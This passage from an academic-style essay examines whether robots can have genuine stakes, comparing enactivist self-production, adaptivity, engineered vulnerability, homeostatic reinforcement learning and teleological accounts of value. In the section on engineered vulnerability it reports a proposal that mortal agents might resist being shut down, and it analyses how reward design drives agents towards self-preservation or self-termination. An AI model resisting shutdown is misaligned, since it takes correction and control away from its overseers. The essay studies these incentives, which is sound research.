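The first three steps describe organisms, and biologists can check them. Step 4 introduces an end and step 5 a value, and critics deny that survival can supply either. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that living things have stakes, not that nothing else does. To defend the claim that stakes require self-production, Froese and Ziemke rely largely on elimination. They argue that neither feedback between sensors and motors nor an added value signal produces concern, and that self-production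 has the right character to do so. This kind of argument depends on considering all the plausible candidates, and they don't consider, for example, whether a capacity to feel could give a system stakes without self-production. They also present self-production and adaptivity as necessary but not sufficient for being an agent, and they expect enactivists to add further requirements, so even robot D might fall short.

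### How adaptivity adds better and worse

Autopoiesis alone supports only an all-or-nothing standard, because a system either produces itself or it doesn't. A starving cell that is still alive is as autopoietic as a well-fed one. By this standard, every event a cell survives is equally good for it. A fatal event is hardly even bad for the cell, since afterwards there is no cell for it to be bad for. Most of what people mean by mattering, such as being hungry or less hungry than before, falls between these extremes.

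Di Paolo filled the gap with adaptivity. He started from a system's viability set, the set of states in which it can survive, which has a boundary and may change over time. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a cell can live with anything from 20 to 100 units of stored fuel. Two cells each have 30 units, but one is losing 2 a minute and the other is gaining 2 a minute. Unless something changes, the first has five minutes to live. When an adaptive cell is close enough to the boundary, it can distinguish losing fuel from gaining it, and it acts to slow or reverse the loss. This takes both monitoring and regulation. A cell with wide limits may survive a temporary loss of fuel without either.

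Bacteria that swim towards sugar are the usual illustration. *Escherichia coli* swims in short, fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It can't steer towards food, but it compares the sugar concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the bacterium gradually drifts towards the sugar.

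Thompson explains meaning at this level with the example of a bacterium in a sugar gradient. A sugar molecule has the same structure whether or not bacteria are present, but it is food only for an organism that can live on it. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for responding to things according to how they affect one's own continued existence. Froese and Ziemke adapt a sequence from Thompson that leads from life to mind. Self-production gives rise to an individual, and adaptivity gives that individual a world of things that help or harm it. Dealing with that world is sense-making, and sense-making is cognition. Enactivists accept that bacteria have cognition by this definition, though many psychologists would not.

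A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is a clear case of adaptivity only if the state of its metabolism affects how it swims. Adaptivity concerns a system's relation to its own limits, and the sugar is outside the cell. Froese and Ziemke specify that an adaptive system monitors its own internal effort, from which it can gauge how serious a disturbance is. A bacterium that tracked sugar in the same way whether it was starving or full would be following a useful cue without monitoring its own condition.

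A deflationist can turn adaptivity into a reward function too, since robot B's drive-reduction reward already favours rising reserves over falling ones when its number is low. But enactivists don't need to claim that adaptivity is mathematically special, because they care about where the limit comes from. If the cell's fuel falls below 20 units, the cell dies. A programmer could write the same limit into robot B, but the robot would work as well as before if its number fell below that limit.

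### The charge that designed variables are arbitrary

Di Paolo directed this argument at robotics in a 2003 paper on "organismically-inspired robotics". Many roboticists at the time hoped to solve the problem of meaning by giving machines bodies that sensed and acted in the world, instead of programs that manipulated symbols. Di Paolo agreed that purposeful behaviour requires a loop between sensing and acting, but denied that the loop is enough. He saw "no sense other than the figurative" in which such a robot cares about what it is doing.

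Froese and Ziemke argue that adding inputs for motives does not give a robot motives. Their example is a robot by the researcher Domenico Parisi whose control network had two additional inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. The inputs affected what the robot did, but in their view describing it as wanting to drink is a metaphor at best, because the "thirst" input stands for thirst only to an observer. The inputs just make the relation between the robot's sensors and its motors more complicated. Froese and Ziemke make the same objection to the "value systems" that many roboticists built in, whose signals reinforce useful behaviour.

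Homeostatic drives and ordinary reward signals are both value systems of this kind, so enactivists and deflationists agree that robots A and B don't differ in kind. A deflationist can stop there, having shown that homeostasis adds nothing to reward, but enactivists also claim that organisms have something at stake and neither robot does.

Froese and Ziemke use an imaginary robot on a table to show why they consider designed variables arbitrary. The example comes from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who had proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint", such as continuing to move around a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke add the constraint that the robot must stay on one side of the table. Under the proposed definition, the robot then stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, although crossing makes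 no difference to the robot. The line matters only to the experimenter, even if the experimenter programs it into the robot. The edge of the table is a less convincing example of an arbitrary constraint, because a fall could break the robot whatever the experimenter thinks.

The same kind of substitution works on robot B. A programmer could rename its "energy" variable "thirst", or make the number rise beside the window instead of at the dock. B would learn to visit the window and would function as well as before. This swap supports the charge of arbitrariness better than the sometimes-cited fact that a designer chose the variable, because anyone could test how the robot works now without knowing who built it or why.

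In a subtler example, Di Paolo himself simulated robots that moved towards lights, each controlled by a network of artificial neurons. Each neuron had a range of acceptable firing rates. Whenever it fired too much or too little, a built-in rule changed the strength of its incoming connections, much as a unit in Ashby's homeostat switched to a new setting when its magnet swung too far. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the best performers, selected robots that approached lights and kept their neurons within range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots turned away from the lights, their neurons went out of range, and the connections began to change. Some eventually started approaching lights again, although they had not been selected for coping with swapped sensors.

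The homeostatic variables produced this impressive adaptation, but Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between stable neurons and successful behaviour is largely arbitrary. Selection happened to join the two, but a network could also evolve whose neurons return to their acceptable range while the robot keeps driving away from the light. That robot would still meet its own internal standard. Later versions strengthened the link, but Froese and Ziemke argue that no such model can remove the problem, because the robot's existence never depends on its neurons staying within the acceptable range. They count a limit set by an evolutionary algorithm as externally imposed, just like one set by a programmer, which raises the question of why the limits that natural selection sets for animals aren't externally imposed too.

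### Two requirements, applied to the four robots

Froese and Ziemke turn the argument into two requirements for artificial agents. The system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interactions with its environment in relation to a viability constraint. They call the first requirement the hard problem of enactive AI. In their view, engineers must meet it by creating conditions in which an agent forms itself, rather than by building the agent piece by piece. They argue that artificial evolution doesn't meet it either, because it selects among individuals whose basic makeup someone has already specified.

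Having a designer does not by itself disqualify a machine. Froese and Ziemke note that autopoiesis classifies a system by what kind of system it is, not by how it behaves or where it came from. If engineers somehow assembled robot D, and it then began to make and repair all of its own parts, it would be autopoietic. Their objection to explicit design is best read as a prediction that it won't work.

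Robot A meets neither requirement. Robot B meets a weak version of the regulation requirement, since it acts to keep a number near a setpoint, and Froese and Ziemke allow that researchers can study regulation using limits imposed from outside. But Robot B doesn't generate its own identity, and they think genuine sense-making requires both that and regulation.

Robot C is harder to classify, because it really does need its battery. Froese and Ziemke nevertheless group battery-powered robots with machines that have nothing to lose, because a robot without power "simply rests its operations until someone recharges it" and does not cease to exist. The substitution test gives a more mixed result. A programmer could reverse C's reward so that it learned to drain its battery, and C would pursue this goal just as readily, but no change to the program could remove its motors' need for charge. The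 connection between C's need and the standard by which it learns is therefore arbitrary, although the need itself is not arbitrary in the way that B's number is.

In robot D the connection is much tighter. If a fault made D regulate itself towards decay, D would eventually fall apart, including the faulty regulator. If robot C had the same fault, a technician could recharge its battery and restore the old program.

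Froese and Ziemke also expect self-production to have a practical benefit. Ordinary homeostasis protects the variables it regulates but leaves other parts of the system exposed, including the regulating mechanism itself. Robot C may keep its charge at the right level and still fail because of a worn bearing or a damaged memory chip. Theorists sometimes describe autopoiesis as second-order homeostasis, in which the system keeps its own organization steady. Such a system would maintain its regulator along with everything else. Nobody had built such a machine when they made this prediction, but engineers could look for the difference in behaviour.

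The phrase "at some level of description" makes the requirement of self-generated identity less strict than it first appears. Froese and Ziemke consider EcoBot-II, a robot by Chris Melhuish and colleagues that gets its electricity from microbes digesting unrefined organic matter. They first compare it to a robot that recharges at a wall socket. EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious because its microbes can die, but its need to maintain its energy supply still comes from outside, and it doesn't produce itself. They then suggest a different perspective. If the robot could gather all its own fuel, its foraging would feed the microbes and the microbes would power its foraging, so neither process could continue without the other.

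This change of perspective is too permissive. Robot C's docking charges its battery, and the charge makes further docking possible, so C also contains two processes that depend on each other. If this mutual dependence were enough for a self-generated identity, many existing robots would have one, and the hard problem would pose little difficulty.

### Nave's objection to equating life with stability

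A stricter version of the enactivist position, by the philosopher Kathryn Nave, excludes such circles. Nave's main target is the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to Penguin Random House's description of *A Drive to Survive*, Nave's 2025 book on the subject, the principle reduces self-preservation to a single requirement, that a living system consistently show the same "most likely" pattern of activity. The theory measures the improbability of a state by its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability:

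$$\text{surprisal}(s) = -\ln p(s)$$

Surprisal rises as a state's probability falls, from about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 to about 6.9 at a probability of 0.001. A living animal's temperature is rarely far outside its normal range, so keeping surprisal low involves keeping temperature, and every other quantity that defines the organism, within its usual bounds.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, the doctoral thesis that preceded the book, objects that this description fits "pendulums and people alike". A pendulum is most likely to be found hanging straight down, and it returns there after a push. Supporters of the principle can then either treat talk of goals as a convenient way of describing any stable system or credit pendulums with goals. Neither option supports the view that organisms really have purposes and pendulums don't.

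Nave's main example is a much more sophisticated regulator, the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. It monitors millions of sensors to keep the network at 400 kilovolts, forecasts demand, and calls on reserves such as a hydroelectric station in Wales when supply falls short. The centre also depends to some extent on its own success. If it failed, the blackout would cut off its electricity, which its backup generators could replace only for a limited time. Like robot C, it is a homeostatic system that needs the variable it regulates.

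Nave argues that this is still the wrong sort of dependence, because only the centre's activity depends on its activity, whereas a living cell's existence does too. The Earth's water cycle also sustains its own activity, through evaporation and rainfall, and nobody now thinks that the weather has goals. The centre's silicon and copper are stable by themselves, so it could sit without power and then resume work as before. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and they last only because the metabolism they make possible keeps repairing and replacing them. Without matter and energy, the cell disintegrates and can't be restarted. By this criterion, robot C belongs with the control centre, and so would EcoBot-II, because its foraging doesn't rebuild its wheels.

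Nave makes this difference precise with a definition from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as a blood vessel channels blood. A system has closure of constraints when its constraints depend on one another for their production and upkeep. Robot C has many constraints, such as the wires that carry its current and the gears that direct its motion, but nothing it does produces them. Robot D would have closure because its parts would exist only through the activity of its other parts. In Nave's view, only systems with closure have their own existence as the goal of what they do.

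Nave also disagrees with earlier enactivists about homeostasis. Froese and Ziemke describe autopoiesis as homeostasis of organization, which treats life as keeping something constant, with organization in place of temperature or glucose. Nave rejects this description because organisms replace their matter and also change in what they can do, often in ways nobody could have listed beforehand, and they depend on these changes to survive. A tadpole that becomes a frog gives up its gills and its diet of algae, and it would die if it kept them. No fixed set of variables and limits could define such a life in advance. New Books Network's summary of *A Drive to Survive* presents the book as extending this criticism to the whole cybernetic tradition.

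This objection is more serious for designers than the charge of arbitrariness, which an engineer could answer by choosing variables that the robot really needs to regulate, such as battery charge and motor temperature. If Nave is right, even a complete and accurate list of these would leave something out, because an organism's needs change as the organism does. Bechtel and Bich reach a milder conclusion from research on body temperature. They keep the concept of homeostasis but treat holding a quantity steady as a means of maintaining the organism.

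### Habits as another kind of self-maintenance

Other enactivists have instead looked for self-maintenance outside metabolism. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) returned to his simulated robots and asked whether habits might count as autonomous identities in addition to the organism that has them. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) examines the related proposal that engineers should build agents with sensorimotor autonomy, meaning stable patterns of sensing and acting that sustain themselves. These patterns are supposed to ground the agent's values.

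Suppose that robot C's docking routine faded unless C practised it, and that each docking strengthened the routine. The routine would then exist only through its own exercise, which is closer to a cell's situation than to a copper wire's. An engineer could produce this effect in software, without a machine that builds its own parts. But only the routine would be at risk, and a routine's survival can conflict with the good of whoever has it. A smoker's habit maintains itself, for example, but the smoker may be worse off for every cigarette that keeps it going. Even if habits alone could ground a robot's values, it would be unclear why losing a habit should be bad for the robot.

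## The case for engineered vulnerability

Some engineers and neuroscientists propose a machine that works less well when it regulates itself badly, as an alternative to self-producing machines or self-sustaining habits. They think a designed variable can give a machine stakes if it affects how well the machinery for sensing, deciding and acting works. Robot C meets this condition, because low charge weakens its motors. Robot B could meet it too if an engineer linked its "energy" number to the speed of its wheels, so the variable doesn't have to be physical.

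### Whose goals?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio ask whose goals a machine pursues, as a challenge to researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A chess program tries to win because its programmers wanted it to win. Man and Damasio propose that an agent in an unpredictable world should also have a "meta-goal of self-preservation", as organisms do. They regard feelings as the mental expression of the state of life in the body, and think that feelings help an organism regulate its behaviour. They therefore suggest that a machine with a process resembling homeostasis might acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its own behaviour that is akin to feeling, but only under certain conditions.

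They look to soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials, and cite work on electronic skin that detects where it is damaged and on circuits that repair themselves. Such a body could supply many graded signals about its own condition, whereas a rigid machine often gives little warning before it breaks.

Self-preserving behaviour alone would not show whose goals a machine pursues. A delivery robot that earns one point per parcel will learn to keep its battery charged, because it can't deliver anything with a flat one. It preserves itself to raise the score its designer chose. Vulnerability is supposed to add a consequence that affects the machine regardless of its score.

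In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) define vulnerability as a causal loop in which an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. They write that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". Suppose robot C uses one unit of charge a minute, and its speed in metres per minute is a tenth of its remaining charge. With 80 units it can travel about 320 metres before it stops, but with 40 units it can travel only about 80. Losing half its charge cuts its range by three quarters, which makes it less likely to reach a charger.

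### A network exposed to what it classifies

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a simple version of this idea on a neural network, a program whose layers of simple units change their connections during training. They criticize earlier projects for labelling arbitrary values "homeostatic", which fairly describes robot B. They wanted a variable that affected how the network itself worked, so they chose its learning rate.

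The learning rate sets the size of each correction. If it is too low, the network keeps associations that no longer apply, and if it is too high, each new example overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones.

The network had two hidden layers, of 80 and 60 units, and learned to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). An image could also excite or inhibit the network by raising or lowering its learning rate. The network used its own classifications to regulate that rate, so misclassifying an image could lead it to regulate itself badly. Man and colleagues conclude that accurate recognition was desirable to the network itself, not only to the people who set the task.

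They then changed the task during training by swapping labels. One swap might relabel images of 3s as 7s and images of 7s as 3s, so the network would have to unlearn both associations. The number of swaps ranged from 0 to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training images). MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the highest rate would mean a swap about every 120 images.

Man and colleagues ran 20 replicates and compared the exposed network with networks whose learning rate stayed constant or wandered at random. With stable labels, the exposed network did slightly worse. Its relative performance improved as label swaps became more frequent, and it did far better than the others when swaps were most frequent. It also coped well when the frequency itself changed. In a 2024 abstract of *Need is All You Need*, they conclude that adding vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

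They also deny that this is reinforcement learning, and say the aim is to "keep playing the game". The denial is correct for this network, which receives no reward after its actions and does not try to accumulate one. But Man later used ordinary reinforcement learning, with Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward, in the 2025 work with Yoshida.

### What the network optimizes

The published algorithm simulates the effect of a new learning rate and accepts the rate if simulated accuracy is higher. This is hill climbing, an ordinary optimization method that keeps a change if it improves a score. The score here is an external standard, accuracy on labels that the experimenters supply. The rule refers to the network's condition only as a means to improve that score.

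A learning rate is also an odd counterpart to body temperature. A mammal at 43°C is in danger in any climate, but the best learning rate depends on how fast the task is changing, and on a stable task it can be zero. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) note in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that programmers often schedule the rate to shrink towards zero during training. A network with a rate of zero stops learning but keeps classifying exactly as before.

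The experiment may show only that an adjustable learning rate beats a fixed one when the task keeps changing. Many methods adjust the rate automatically, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their network against Adam, one of the most widely used. Even a win over Adam would have been weak evidence. Degris and colleagues tested several methods on a problem with 20 inputs, of which 15 were irrelevant and 5 had effects that flipped between +1 and −1 from time to time. Adam did slightly worse than a learner with a single fixed rate, because it gave every input nearly the same rate.

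IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, did much better. It keeps a running average of recent corrections for each input. If the latest correction points the same way as the average, earlier corrections were too small and the method raises that input's learning rate. If it points the other way, the method lowers the rate. IDBD learned low rates for the irrelevant inputs and high rates for the changing ones, and matched a learner whose rates the researchers had set to the best fixed values. It can't directly replace the exposed network's rule, since it was designed for linear problems and its own settings are very sensitive to the scale of the data. But it shows that a learner can adapt its learning rate to a changing task without being vulnerable to anything.

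Results similar to the exposed network's also appear in work unrelated to vulnerability. In *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses*, Sakaue, Bao and Cao (2025) tested a rule that sets the size of each correction from the current error. They used artificial data and MNIST, and flipped the labels 1, 10 or 100 times. With few flips, their rule did slightly worse than AdaGrad, a standard adaptive method. With more flips, it did increasingly better.

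A simple additional control would have helped explain the needful network's benefit. A random number generator could propose the new learning rates, and the network could accept or reject them by the same test of simulated accuracy. If this network did equally well, the benefit would come from the acceptance test and not from using the digits to generate the changes.

### Sensitivity, vulnerability and mortality

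Damasio also contributed to a more general account of what exposure involves. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start from two ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger, that an agent is part of the world in which it acts and that it lives with the constant possibility of its own end. They translate these into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

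- An agent is sensitive to a state of the world if that state changes how its sensors, its policy or its actuators (the parts that carry out its actions) work.
- A terminal state is one from which the agent can reach no other state, whatever it does.
- Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, and health is its likelihood of keeping that ability over some period.
- An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes in its sensors, policy or actuators make it more likely to enter a terminal state.
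- An agent is mortal if it faces terminal states from which no outside reset brings it back.

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that even an ordinary simulated learner is slightly sensitive, since rewards from its environment change its policy. Robot B has this minimal sensitivity. In robot C, low charge also changes the motors, which makes a flat battery more likely, so C is vulnerable if a flat battery counts as a terminal state. It is unclear whether it does, because Christov-Moore and colleagues exclude states from which an external reset rescues the agent, but also allow that outsiders may restore parts of a system whose state was terminal from its own perspective.

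By these definitions, Man and colleagues' network is sensitive but hardly vulnerable. The images change how it learns, but it still works when its learning rate is zero. A rate that is somewhat too high damages what the network has learned, but it can relearn this at a lower rate.

*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) offers a related criterion that replaces biological survival with persistence, which is more abstract. A system meets it only if it must maintain its own state to keep functioning and can fail to do so. This criterion excludes B but admits C, so it is weaker than Nave's.

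Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that changes in a vulnerable agent's predicted integrity could form the basis of positive and negative feeling. For instance, if a door closed between robot C and its dock, and the robot's predicted chance of lasting the day fell from 95% to 80%, the change would count as bad. They also expect mortal agents to build better models of the world, avoid irreversible actions and care for other agents on whom their future depends. They acknowledge that such agents might resist being shut down.

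They report no experiment of their own and cite other people's results as support. They outline simulations that researchers could build, in which an agent's eyesight depends on its energy, its motors wear out, or damage erases part of its memory. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida also discuss a hypothetical design without testing it. For now, the claim that vulnerability produces these abilities is a proposal for research.

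### An experiment that would isolate vulnerability

To find out what vulnerability contributes, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the learning signal the same. Two simulated robots could run the same program, read the same kind of charge gauge and receive the same reward for each fall in drive, but low charge would weaken the motors and blur the sensors of only one. Any difference in what they learned would come from that vulnerability.

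But coping with weak motors might teach the first robot something regardless of what caused the weakness. Psychologists handle a similar problem with a yoked control, an animal that receives the same shocks as another animal but can't prevent them. A third robot could suffer the same impairments as the first, at the same moments, whatever its own charge. If the first robot still learned something that the third did not, the likely reason would be that its own regulation determined how much damage it suffered.

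*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes the nearest existing experiment. Its simulated agent starts with 350 points of health and cannot regain any it loses. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, which the agent may answer or refuse, and the agent may also ask for protection. Answering uses 1.75 points, and refusing with an appeal for protection uses 0.25. Without protection, ageing removes about 4 points per encounter at full health and nearly twice as much close to death. The agent learns which ways of speaking persuade which partners to protect it. Its reward is the change in its expected remaining life, and Chen and Chen present this as a form of homeostatic reinforcement learning.

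After 60 encounters, the researchers copied each agent into three conditions. In one, damage accumulated until the agent died. In another, the program restored the agent's health after every encounter. In the third, health never changed. They ran the experiment with 200 agents and repeated it with 200 more. Choosing the right form of words raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in every condition. The mortal agents adjusted their choices to their health slightly more than agents in the two control conditions did. Being frail rather than healthy shifted an additional 1.6% or so of the total probability from some actions to others.

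This comparison doesn't isolate vulnerability, because the learning signal changed along with the damage. The mortal agents maximized expected remaining life, whereas the control agents maximized a score of 4 points for protection minus the cost of the action. That score doesn't include health, so it is unsurprising that the control agents paid less attention to health. Moreover, a mortal agent chooses by calculating its expected remaining life after the next encounter from its current health and a built-in model of its body. Given the same health, experience and objective, it would make the same choice even if the program were about to restore its health.

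The damage also only lowers a number, leaving the rules by which the agent learns and chooses intact until the number reaches zero and the agent's simulation stops. Chen and Chen acknowledge that their agent lacks the stronger kind of vulnerability, in which sensors, actuators and the physical basis of the policy can all decay.

Yoshida and Man in effect ran the reverse experiment, keeping the danger the same and varying the signal. In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other supply. The run ends if either of them goes without energy for ten steps in a row. In a more elaborate version, two agents move around a field, and an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other feeds it, which counts as vulnerability by Yoshida and Man's own definition.

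The agents learned to help only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. Agents rewarded only for reducing their own drive did not learn to help, even when they could observe how hungry the partner was. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result in support of their account of care, and it does show that a need can extend to someone else. But the agents whose reward function left out the partner's drive were equally vulnerable, and they did not learn to help.

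### Damage and death as parts of a decision problem

A deflationist can reply to the whole proposal on formal grounds, regardless of any experimental results. The transition function of the standard decision problem can represent damage and death. For example, "move forward" takes a robot with low charge a shorter distance, and a flat battery is a state that no action can leave. B and C therefore face different problems of the same mathematical type.

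Recent engineering proposals often have exactly this form. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of machines that monitor their internal condition, gives the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c_H$$

where $c_H$ is a cost for leaving the safe range of the internal variables and λ is the weight of that cost. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. A subtraction doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 1, an action that earns 8 points and does 5 points' worth of internal harm still nets 3. The designer can raise λ, but a sufficiently valuable task will again outweigh the harm unless the cost has no upper limit.

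The formal reply also exposes a gap in the idea that mortality makes an agent value its life. Take an agent that receives a penalty equal to its drive at every step. Suppose that its drive stays at 1 and γ is 0.9. Living on is worth

$$-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - \dots = -\frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = -10$$

If rewards stop at death, death has a value of 0. A reward-maximizing agent that can switch itself off will do so. Such an agent is mortal and has a homeostatic variable, but it has no preference for life.

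The preference depends on how the designer scores the two outcomes:

| Scoring | Living on | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 per step, nothing after death | −10 | 0 |
| The same, plus 2 points for every step alive | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 per step, and of 5 per step after death | −10 | −50 |

The extra 2 points reverse the choice only because the agent can die. If it couldn't, they would add the same 20 points to every policy. Rewarding the fall in drive doesn't remove the problem either. An agent that stays at a drive of 1 earns nothing, but if its drive counts as 0 after death, it earns 1 point for dying.

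This arithmetic may help explain why Yoshida and Man's agents let their partners starve. If an agent starts at its setpoint and earns reward only for reducing its own drive, its expected total reward from staying alive is never above zero, because it has to lose points before it can win them back. It therefore has no incentive to prevent the run from ending.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that an agent that maximizes value treats death exactly like entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. The result holds for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and for a version of it that knows its environment from the start. They define death as the point at which an agent stops receiving observations. If an action leads to one observation with probability 0.7 and to another with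 probability 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is the probability of dying. The version that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and some action has an expected reward above zero. If its rewards are always negative, it will seek certain death whenever it can. They observe that the range of the rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself.

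They also found that an agent can't learn how dangerous the world is merely by surviving in it. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that each step carries a 10% risk of death or none. After surviving ten steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at about 26%, and after thirty steps at about 4%, even if the danger is real and unchanged. Only its own death would show that it was wrong, and by then it can't learn. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that mortal agents will become cautious by experiencing irreversibility directly. An agent could learn that caution from non-fatal losses, such as a broken sensor that nobody can replace, so vulnerability supports their hope better than mortality does.

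### What exposure adds

Christov-Moore and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because their agents would maximize empowerment rather than minimize a penalty. Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can influence its future. In a simple world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about within some period. A robot that can reach eight positions has an empowerment of 3 bits, and a robot with a jammed motor, which can reach only its current position, has 0. A dead agent can't influence anything, so it also has 0. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore avoids death without a separate bonus for survival.

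A deflationist will notice that this is the safe case in the theorem of Martin and colleagues, because empowerment is never negative and equals zero at death. If a designer subtracted 4 bits from it at every step but still scored death as 0, a robot whose empowerment never exceeded 3 bits would score higher by dying. Empowerment is a more principled choice than an arbitrary survival bonus because its definition fixes its zero point, but it is still a quantity that somebody instructed the agent to maximize.

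The formal reply is harder to defend when damage reaches the policy or the learning rule. If a fault makes robot C's processor replace three out of ten chosen actions with random ones, a theorist can add this to the transition function. But suppose that low charge erases part of what C has learned, or alters its learning rule. The standard picture separates an agent that chooses from an environment that responds, and here the part that chooses is changing too. A theorist can restore the separation by treating the whole program as part of the state and asking which initial program would collect the most reward on average. That problem is well defined, but the designer solves it by choosing a program, and the robot's own learning may no longer move towards the solution. This kind of vulnerability does limit how far a machine can be described as a reward maximizer, but none of the experiments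 so far has tested it.

A robot's preferences therefore need not match its physical exposure. If robot B loses a thousand points whenever its number reaches zero, it will work hard to avoid an event that does nothing to its machinery. A robot C with a constant penalty and an off switch will shut itself down, although this really does stop its motors and processor. Advocates of engineered vulnerability can reasonably say that B has only a score to lose, while something happens to C. But they still need a reason to think that shutdown is bad for C. They can't get one from the reward function, because a programmer can make the same event count as good or bad.

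One response is to require both exposure and a learning signal that tracks it, so that the robot learns to avoid the states that actually impair it. This would exclude robot B and the robot that switches itself off, and it would admit an ordinary robot C that learns to keep its battery charged. It would also admit many machines that few people would say have concerns, such as a laptop that learns when to dim its screen to save power. Candia-Rivera recommends building such regulation into machines, but describes artificial systems in the same review as having no existential concern, only computational proxies for it.

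## Other accounts of genuine value: history, desire and feeling

If a laptop that learns to save its battery has no concerns, exposure to damage may be the wrong test for having them. Some philosophers look instead to the history that gave a state its purpose, to what a system's learning makes it pursue, or to whether the system feels anything. Researchers who study groups of interacting machines have proposed defining a stake purely by behaviour.

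### Purposes from a history of selection

A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it has stopped pumping. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers explain this by the history of hearts. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors reproduce. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists, and a trait that fails to produce this effect malfunctions. A glacier also changes its surroundings, but Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that there is nothing a glacier is supposed to do.

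This account derives standards of success from natural processes, without a designer or a mind, and separates what a state is for from what it happens to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose nerves then cause that serve. The belief causes the fault, but causing faults is not its function, so the player doesn't desire one.

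The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could give an individual animal's states a purpose. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird eats them for a reason. He required learning because otherwise a thermostat might count as acting for a reason, as might the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

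By this standard, robots A, B and C all have purposes. Training strengthened A's movements because they led to docking, and B's because they brought its number closer to 100. If an engineer trains B and copies the finished program into C, the purpose of C's movements is also to keep a number in memory near 100, because the training involved no battery. Their purpose becomes keeping C charged only once C learns from its own gauge. Robot D has purposes if selection, design or learning shaped its parts, but not if it came together by chance, however well it maintains itself.

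That last verdict is hard to accept. A flower that formed by chance would make nectar and attract pollinators like any other, and acid would seem to be just as bad for it. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler deny that the chance flower has a good of its own. They reply that they know of no explanation other than selection for why acid rain is bad for an ordinary maple, and that denying that the maple has a good would be worse. Butlin similarly holds that a human replica formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account allows a less drastic reply. It lets functions come from contributions to an organism's persistence as well as from selection and learning, so even a chance-formed D would have some purposes. *Teleology and biocentrism* (Holm, 2017) also challenges Basl and Sandler's reliance on selection, and considers basing purpose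 on an organism's organization, which brings the account close to enactivism.

Basl and Sandler also reach the awkward conclusion that artifacts have a good of their own. They argue that a maple's parts exist because of what they did for its ancestors, so the tree is organized towards ends, and whatever serves those ends is good for it. The same reasoning applies to a thermos, which has a lid because people chose lids for what they do. Basl and Sandler look for a difference that would exclude artifacts and don't find one. Saying that only living things count assumes the conclusion, unless someone can explain what it is about life that matters. Requiring that a thing respond to disturbances wouldn't exclude all artifacts either, since computers speed up their fans when they get hot and quarantine infected files. So Basl and Sandler accept this result for artifacts, and suggest that soaking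 in water would be bad for a cast-iron pan even after humans had died out. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Basl turns the argument against people who believe that all living things matter morally in his later book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. They must either give up the welfare of unfeeling organisms or grant moral status to many things that nobody wants to grant it to.

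Basl and Sandler's distinction between having an interest in something and taking an interest in it keeps this conclusion from being absurd. A maple has an interest in sunlight, but it doesn't care about sunlight. The distinction also makes the view much less relevant to robots, because nearly every manufactured object has interests of the kind a thermos has, and the engineers who gave machines internal needs were hoping for machines that take an interest.

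### Desire as whatever drives learning

Desire is a more promising place to look for that. The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recalls Warren Quinn's objection to it. Quinn imagined a man, "Radioman", who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on.

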